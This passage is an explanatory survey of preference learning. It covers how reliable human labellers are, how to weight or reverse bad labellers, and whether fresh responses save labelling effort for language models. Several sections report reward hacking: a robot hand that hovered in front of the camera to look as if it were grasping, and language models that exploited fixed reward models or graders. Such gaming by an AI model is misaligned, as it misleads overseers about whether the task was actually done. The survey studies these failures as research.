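The best figures on agreement come from language tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers chose the same one of four texts about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed with their hired labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Another team that year stayed in close contact with its labellers while they judged summaries, and agreed with them 77% of the time. In a 2022 project, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

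To compare this with the faults above, suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently picks it with probability $a$. Two people then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to $a = 0.84$, or 16% wrong answers per person. That is higher than the 10% error rate in B-Pref and about the level at which preference learning collapsed in the button-pressing test. However, people's errors probably cluster on close pairs, so they should do less damage than random errors at the same rate.

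Robot studies provide less evidence about agreement. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people compared clips of simulated robot hands, and most of their average preferences agreed. Each person saw a different random selection of clips, which may explain some of the disagreement.

It's also unclear how often people would change their answers if asked again. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that the preferences implied by people's ratings differ significantly from those implied by their rankings, so the form of the question matters. In the window-opening study by Cao and colleagues, no volunteer labelled the same run twice. Repeating 20 of the 400 questions would have taken less than two minutes and shown roughly how consistent the volunteers were.

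### The same method with real labels

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for one method on seven sets of recordings, with scripted labels and with human ones. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. All of the drop came from the two-legged walker, whose scores fell from 108 to 91 on one set and from 66 to 59 on the other. The average over the remaining five sets barely changed.

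Inexperience doesn't explain this pattern. Four people from outside robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks, where the loss was close to zero. The walker labels came from a public collection whose labellers, according to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), were experts who followed set criteria. Perhaps the experts applied those criteria correctly, but the criteria differed from the benchmark's reward. The small average loss is only weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because agents can do well on some popular sets of recordings even with a meaningless reward.

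Human labels can work as well as scripted ones, or better. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), two methods gave similar results with human and scripted labels, while a third did much worse with scripted labels. The researchers conclude that the two kinds shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. A ranking of methods based on scripted labels may therefore not hold with human labels, even if the average scores are similar.

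### When people prefer the lower-scoring clip

Five volunteers taught a simulated arm to open a window by comparing pairs of clips. Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's programmed reward on the screen, intending it as a tiebreaker. They show one pair with different totals and report that most labellers chose the clip with the lower total in comparisons of this kind. Their explanation is that a clip can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't say how often this happened.

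The reward formula makes this plausible. It gives up to 10 points per step, depending on how close the gripper is to the handle and how far the window has moved towards its open position. It does not reward smooth movement or a direct path, so an arm that jerks about near the handle can score higher than one that approaches smoothly from further away.

The volunteers may have made mistakes. If each of five people picks the wrong clip 20% of the time, at least three of them will do so on about 6% of pairs, so researchers looking for an example among hundreds of pairs would find several. But these volunteers could see the totals, so they seem less likely than usual to have chosen the lower number carelessly. They may also have judged each clip by how good its decisions were given where it started, as the regret account predicts.

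Whether such a choice is an error depends on what the robot is for. If the only goal is to open the window, a label that favours graceful movement can slow learning. If the arm will work next to people, the volunteers may have noticed a real fault in the reward formula. The walker that hopped on one leg also got top scores under its programmed reward, so a person who marked it down would have been counted as wrong in a comparison with that reward. Agreement with the benchmark is a fair measure of attention on easy pairs, but it doesn't measure judgement well where the benchmark leaves something out, which is where human labels are most useful.

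Showing the disputed pairs to several people independently can help separate the two explanations. If they agree with one another but not with the formula, the formula is probably missing something. If they split evenly, the clips are probably too similar to rank reliably. In the window-opening study, the team's method still learned even though the volunteers' labels departed from the formula.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a labeller

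Combining several people's labels can help even without a special method. When Shin and colleagues pooled the answers of their six participants, they got better results than with most individuals' answers. They suspect this was because the system could select from 600 answers instead of 100, not because errors cancelled out.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) estimates how reliable each person is and combines their answers accordingly, instead of taking a majority vote. In its experiments, everyone labels every pair. With four people, each query needs four answers, which offsets much of the reduction in labels from using an efficient learning method.

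Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid this repetition. Suppose four people label different clips of an arm sweeping an object into a hole. Three are reliable, and the fourth has misread the instructions and picks the worse clip. The method learns one reward model for everyone and a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each person $k$. It predicts that person's choice as

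$$P_k(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha_k\left[\hat R(\sigma_1) - \hat R(\sigma_2)\right]\right)$$

If the reward model scores the first clip 2 points higher than the second, the predicted probability of picking the first is 0.88 for someone with a trust of 1, 0.5 for someone with a trust of 0, and 0.12 for the fourth person, whose trust is −1. The answer from the person with a trust of 0 has no effect on the scores. When the fourth person picks the second clip, training raises the first clip's score with a strength of 0.12, as it would if a reliable person had picked the first.

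The system starts with no information about who is reliable, and gives all clips the same score and all four people the same trust value. The first update therefore works like a vote, which the three reliable people win. Once the model ranks clips roughly correctly, the fourth person's answers keep contradicting its ranking, and training lowers that person's trust value below zero. The trust value of someone who guesses tends towards zero.

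The vote is essential because reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels alone can't show which version is right. In a test without a robot, the method found the correct version in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one reversed, and in none with one reliable and three reversed. The equal start also matters. When the reward model began with large random scores, the method found the correct version in only 36% of runs with three reliable labellers and one reversed.

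On the sweeping task, with one of four labellers giving reversed answers, the method reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE hardly ever succeeded, and a method that filters out suspicious answers reached about half the new method's rate. The gap narrowed when the fourth labeller guessed instead. In a walking test with 500 labels, two reliable labellers and three who guessed produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the guessers with a labeller who gave reversed answers raised the score to 533, because consistently wrong answers provide information, unlike guesses.

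These labellers were all programs, and few real people are wrong so consistently. The model gives each person a single trust value for the entire run, so it would fit someone who confuses the two keys for a whole session but not someone who tires halfway through. When the simulated opponent reversed only some of its answers, its trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method gave its answers little weight.

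Hosseini and colleagues also warn that reversing a dissenter's labels may override a legitimate preference. If four people reward speed and the fifth consistently prefers slow, careful movement, the method could count the fifth person's reversed labels as further evidence for speed, because it assumes that everyone wants the same thing and has no way to test whether that is true. A team would do well to ask people what they were looking for before reversing their labels.

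### When the clip misleads everyone

Even an attentive person can judge only what the clip shows. A clip may end just before a crash, or start too late to show why a robot is moving slowly. The camera angle can also be misleading. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

The hand could learn to hover without any intent to deceive, because its reward model predicted what the evaluator would approve of and training favoured whatever earned approval most easily. Suppose the evaluator sometimes notices the gap between hand and object, and the reward model ends up giving 3 points for a real grasp, 2 for hovering and 0 for a miss. A hand that grasps successfully half the time and otherwise misses averages 1.5 points, while one that always hovers averages 2. Training will favour hovering, even though the reward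 model correctly ranks a real grasp above it.

Fresh labels don't solve this problem by themselves. If the agent hovers more often, the evaluator gets more clips of hovering from the same bad angle. Adding more evaluators doesn't help much, since they all watch the same video. A method that favours the majority answer could even reverse the answers of the one person who spotted the gap.

Tests with scripted labellers cannot reveal this failure. The labellers read the positions of the hand and the object directly from the simulator, so the camera angle does not affect their labels. A method may perform very well in hundreds of scripted runs and still learn to hover when a person judges it by video.

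### Does better behaviour get harder to judge?

Some evidence suggests that labels become less reliable as behaviour improves, mainly because good attempts look alike. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, the reward model's preferences became more neutral with each round of training. The researchers interpret this as the model learning to make finer distinctions about which movements look human. It may also mean that the remaining differences were too small for people to judge consistently. Experiments by Mu and colleagues give some support to the second interpretation, because people's answers matched the programmed reward less often as the clips got closer in quality.

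Neither result shows that optimised behaviour fools people more often. To test that, researchers would need to show people clips from early and late in training, ask whether the task had succeeded, and check the answers against the simulator. Asking people to compare the clips isn't enough, since two hovering hands can look equally successful.

The remedy depends on the cause. If good attempts look too similar, the system can choose clips that differ more, or let people answer with a tie. If people weigh several qualities differently, researchers can give them written rules and collect a separate preference for each, as suggested in a 2022 proposal that Kaufmann and colleagues cite. For the robot hand, one rule might concern the grip and another the smoothness of the movement. People can't apply the grip rule if the camera doesn't show the grip, so they need a better view, such as the one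 OpenAI's white lines gave. A longer clip, in which the hand has to lift the object, would probably work too, but each answer would take a few more seconds.

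## Do fresh labels also save effort for language models?

Fresh labels can save a lot of effort for language models too, at least in experiments where a program gives the labels. In a 2026 study at Google DeepMind, a model needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons of its recent responses to do as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected before training. Part of that saving came from choosing better questions. In other experiments, weaker models learned more from stored responses than from their own, and one model barely improved with fresh responses, apparently because it exploited the reward model that judged it.

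### From clips to responses

A language model responds to a prompt, such as a question or a request for a summary. The model is the policy, and its response takes the place of a clip. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model can learn from these choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula, but it usually gives the whole response one score instead of adding up scores for each step.

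A language model can write a new pair of responses in seconds, with no robot to reset or break. Most of the human time goes on reading and judging, which typically took two to seven minutes per pair in the story-rating study. A team can avoid paying people to do this by reusing a public collection of stored comparisons. But other models, or an older version of the same one, wrote the responses in it, so distribution shift can arise.

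Suppose a team plans to collect 12,000 comparisons. It could label pairs written entirely by the untrained model, then train on them all. It could instead work in four rounds of 3,000, using the newly trained model to write the pairs for the next round, or update the model after every few dozen comparisons. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first approach offline and uses "online" for any scheme that collects more comparisons as training goes on. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* notes that many supposedly online methods collect their data in batches.

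The difference between offline and online training is a matter of degree, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes with a single number, $s$. The copy of the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights every $s$ training steps. At $s = 1$ the copy is always current, and as $s$ grows the training becomes closer to offline.

### Four ways to collect 200,000 comparisons

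*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the DeepMind study, compared four methods on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example responses but not on preferences. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64.

| Method | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
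|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Random | Retraining from the start every 400 batches |
| Online | Current model | Random, from 16 responses | After every batch |
| Information-directed | Current model | Most disagreement, from 16 responses | After every batch |

During the experiment, a reward model trained on real human choices supplied all the labels in place of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma. It scored both responses, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and drew the label at random with that probability, so it sometimes picked the response with the lower score.

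This simulator also measured success by comparing each trained model's response with the starting model's on 1,000 separate prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator preferred the trained model's response, so 50% means no improvement.

Periodic training does better when the periods are shorter, but each period requires a new reward model and a new policy. The online method avoids this by adjusting the existing ones slightly after every batch. If the reward model gives the first response a probability $p$ of winning, the update changes how likely the model is to write that response again with a strength of

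$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Without $\epsilon$, a response with a 0.731 chance of winning gets a push of +0.231, and its rival gets −0.231. Models trained this way improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Going back to an earlier version or learning more slowly limited the damage, but also the final performance. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by adding $\epsilon$, a small positive constant they call an affirmative nudge, to both pushes. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the pushes would be +0.281 and −0.181. Making one response less likely makes other text more likely, including nonsense, and the nudge may help because it slightly favours text the model has written.

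The information-directed method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the system requests a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most.

This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to reach a win rate that offline training reached only with 200,000. If a person needed a minute per comparison, that would mean about 330 hours of reading instead of 3,300. However, the model updates after every 64 comparisons, so the work would be hard to divide among many people. Sixty-four people could each judge one comparison per batch, but they would all have to be available for the same 313 rounds.

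### How much comes from freshness?

The tenfold saving came from the complete method. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article about the study, notes that the periodic and plain online methods beat offline training but did not match the information-directed method. Fresh responses with randomly chosen pairs therefore saved labels, but less than tenfold.

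The gap between the two online methods is fairly good evidence that choosing which pairs to label helps, because the methods train in almost the same way. The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret. The online method also has the nudge, and it trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, including responses to extra prompts that nobody labels at that point, while offline training uses random pairs. These differences may explain some of the apparent benefit of fresh labels.

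The periodic method's results at 20,000 labels can't show whether fresh labels save effort either. The method's first retraining came after 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, so until then all its labels were on the starting model's responses, as in offline training.

Choosing pairs by disagreement seems to suit text better than robot clips, where it often picks two clips that look alike. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A person can tell the second pair apart at a glance. But Asghari and colleagues chose this example because it was simple and extreme, and two long answers with different reasoning could take much longer to judge.

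Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting which pairs to label brought no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and made each round of questions and training take about 20 times as long. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on the models' own fresh responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like contrastive preference learning, DPO updates the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. AI models gave the labels.

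The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they selected pairs differently. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts where the model was uncertain what to write, then took the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The model can predict the preferred answer in those pairs most confidently, so the labels may have taught it little. The DeepMind method selects pairs on which its predictions disagree.

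Selection did make training more stable for one model, Gemma-2B. Training it on random pairs to avoid harmful responses lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training with 1 billion. Nobody ran either experiment. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate,

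$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the results. They then extended the curves and read off how many labels each method would need for the same win rate.

For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at 1 million, each doubling of the information-directed labels has to match a roughly 4.5-fold increase in offline labels. The study had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection assumes that this pattern continues to five times the largest measured amount for the information-directed method and 5,000 times for the offline one. The tenfold figure is much better supported than this projection, which a small error in either exponent $b$ would change enormously.

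Even that figure depends on one simulator, which both gave the labels and graded the finished models, so a model that learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well. The simulator may be hard to exploit because Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than Gemma, but only a test with real people would show how much of the saving remains.

### When stored responses teach more

The stored data in DeepMind's offline method came entirely from the starting model, as in the 2017 experiment with labels only at the start. Stored data from other writers may contain better responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared such data with models' own responses to the same prompts. They trained three models for two rounds with DPO, using an AI preference model to label the pairs from both sources. The table shows each model's length-adjusted win rate, in percent,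 against reference responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark.

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored responses | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

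In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on stored ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from stored ones, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own. But once Zephyr had trained on stored responses, it gained 12.5 points from its own responses, compared with 3.0 from more stored ones.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first, the model rarely writes anything good, so comparing its responses mostly shows which of two poor texts is better. This resembles the Atari games in which an agent never reached anything worth rewarding. At this stage, the model needs varied examples to learn what people like. Later, it can write good responses itself, and it learns more from comparing high-quality ones.

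They tested this explanation by training Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points and the stored responses raised it by 12.7. In the second round, when Zephyr had already been trained on stored responses, the Llama-3 responses raised it by 8.6 points and more stored responses raised it by 3.0. Zephyr's own responses still did best in that round, so quality probably wasn't their only advantage.

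The researchers also propose a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the model with each of two stored ones. If the stored responses win more often, the team should train on them, and otherwise on the model's own. The test predicted the better choice every time for Llama-3 and Phi-2. It failed once for Zephyr, when it favoured the model's own responses after a first round of training on them, but stored responses led to a larger gain.

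For two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, stored responses were better in every comparison. When Llama-3 trained with a different method, SLiC-HF, on stored responses and then on fresh responses of its own, its win rate fell to 12.7%, about half its level before any training. These experiments measured how much a fixed amount of data helped, not how many human labels each model needed. Still, they make it doubtful that a team with a weak model should pay for fresh labels straight away.

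### Fresh responses, old judge

A model that writes good responses can also gain nothing from fresh ones if the judge scoring them is unreliable. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained language models in several European languages. They scored each model's responses with a fixed reward model and paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. Responses from the model itself worked better than those from another model. EuroLLM-9B matched or beat its starting score in most tests when it learned from its own responses. When it learned from those of the smaller aya-3B, its scores often barely changed or fell. Aya-3B was also the weaker model, which may explain part of the difference.

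Zhang and colleagues then tested whether EuroLLM-9B should keep writing new responses during training. Training on responses it had written beforehand raised its score by about 0.6 points on a set of Danish tasks. When it wrote new responses throughout training, its score stayed within 0.2 points of where it began. The researchers think the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases, which continuous training reinforced. The difference is small, and they call the result only suggestive because it covers one language and the run with new responses chose from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

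This experiment kept the reward model fixed, so it tested fresh responses without fresh human judgement. A fixed reward model keeps rewarding any response that exploits its errors.

Oh and colleagues saw a clearer case of this with a weak judge, a small model called DeBERTa. Some models beat their starting versions in more than 90% of its comparisons but lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on general benchmarks. Win rate alone would have made the training look very successful. The DeepMind study also relied on the simulator's win rate, although its judge was much stronger.

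Before paying for fresh labels, a team could have people compare some of its model's responses with stored ones, then check whether its automatic judge gives the same answers. At a minute per comparison, making four comparisons for each of 200 prompts would take about 13 hours. If the model's responses usually lose, stored data is probably the better starting point. If the judge's answers differ from people's, generating more responses for it to score is unlikely to help.

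### Written feedback from an expert

Some responses take an expert so long to assess that collecting even 20,000 comparisons would be impossible. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to learn more from each assessment by using written criticism as well as a score. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI alignment research, using stronger Claude models in place of the expert.

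The expert assesses only some of the responses. A cheaper model, the grader, scores the rest, as a reward model would. Training against the original grader improved the responses for at most a few hundred steps, after which the grader's scores kept rising while the expert's scores fell. The system therefore collects criticism of the latest responses, updates the grader and continues training.

Ye and Benton tried two ways of updating the grader. One turns the criticism into a rubric, a written marking guide that goes into the grader's instructions. The other fine-tunes the grader to reproduce the expert's written assessments. The table compares both with training in which the expert scored every response, which raised the expert's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The last column shows how much of this gain each method achieved.

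| Model | Method | Expert assessments | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Rubrics | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Light fine-tuning | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Heavy fine-tuning | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Rubrics | 30 times fewer | about 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 10 times fewer | 100% |

The 50-fold saving therefore came with only about a third of the improvement. Rubrics were even less useful for Haiku 4.5, because the original grader had already achieved 39% of the gain without any rubric, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. Revising the rubrics more than once hardly helped either model.

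The written criticism mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B's grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in heavy fine-tuning, the model began to exploit the grader within 200 steps of every update. In a smaller test, criticism alone worked as well as criticism with scores. Leaving out scores would suit human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 67.

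However, Ye and Benton got graders no closer to the expert by choosing which responses the expert saw than by selecting them at random. They tried building rubrics and examples from the responses on which the grader's own scores varied most, and from those on which it disagreed most with the expert.

These savings come from comparing occasional with constant assessment, not fresh labels with stored ones. They are also measured in assessments rather than hours. The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 assessments, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. Light fine-tuning used about 7,500, which would take 1,250 hours. That is far less than the 25,000 hours needed to score every story, but still most of a year's full-time work. An AI expert's criticism may also be easier for another language model to learn from than a person's. The study covered two tasks, with only one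 or two runs of each method.

### When two fresh responses teach nothing

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that, in the worst case, learning from fresh batches has an exponential advantage over any method that only compares responses from the starting model. Stored pairs can't cover answers that the starting model hardly ever writes. With fresh batches, each round of training can make excellent answers more common, so later comparisons are more likely to include them.

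But Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a model can also keep collecting labels on the wrong fresh responses. Suppose it can give only three answers: A, worth 1 point, and B and C, worth nothing. Some methods encourage exploration by favouring answers that might be much better than a reference answer. If A is the reference and nobody has compared it with anything, B and C both look promising. The model therefore writes B and C, and a person compares them. The comparison reveals nothing about A, so the model writes B and C again.

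With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$$

rounds, during which the model stays at least half a point below the best possible score. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the method considers possible, and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model can be stuck for about 11,000 comparisons. If $\beta$ is 0.05, it can be stuck for more than 240 million.

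Comparing every new answer with one from the starting model can also fail. Suppose the starting model nearly always gives an answer worth 0, and two better answers are worth 8 and 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both beat the starting model's answer more than 99.9% of the time, so thousands of comparisons may not show which is better. When the two are compared directly, the answer worth 10 wins 88% of the time.

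Li and Yan's method compares an answer from the current model with one from the previous version, so the standard of comparison rises as the model improves. They prove that the total loss over $T$ comparisons grows no faster than about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no exponential waiting time. For a small $\beta$ this is close to $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound on the average loss.

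The proof covers a single question with a fixed list of possible answers, and the guarantee gets weaker as the list gets longer. A real language model can write so many different responses that the formula can't predict how many labels training would need. But the idea would be easy to test, because a team would only have to keep the previous version of its model and use it to write one response in each pair.
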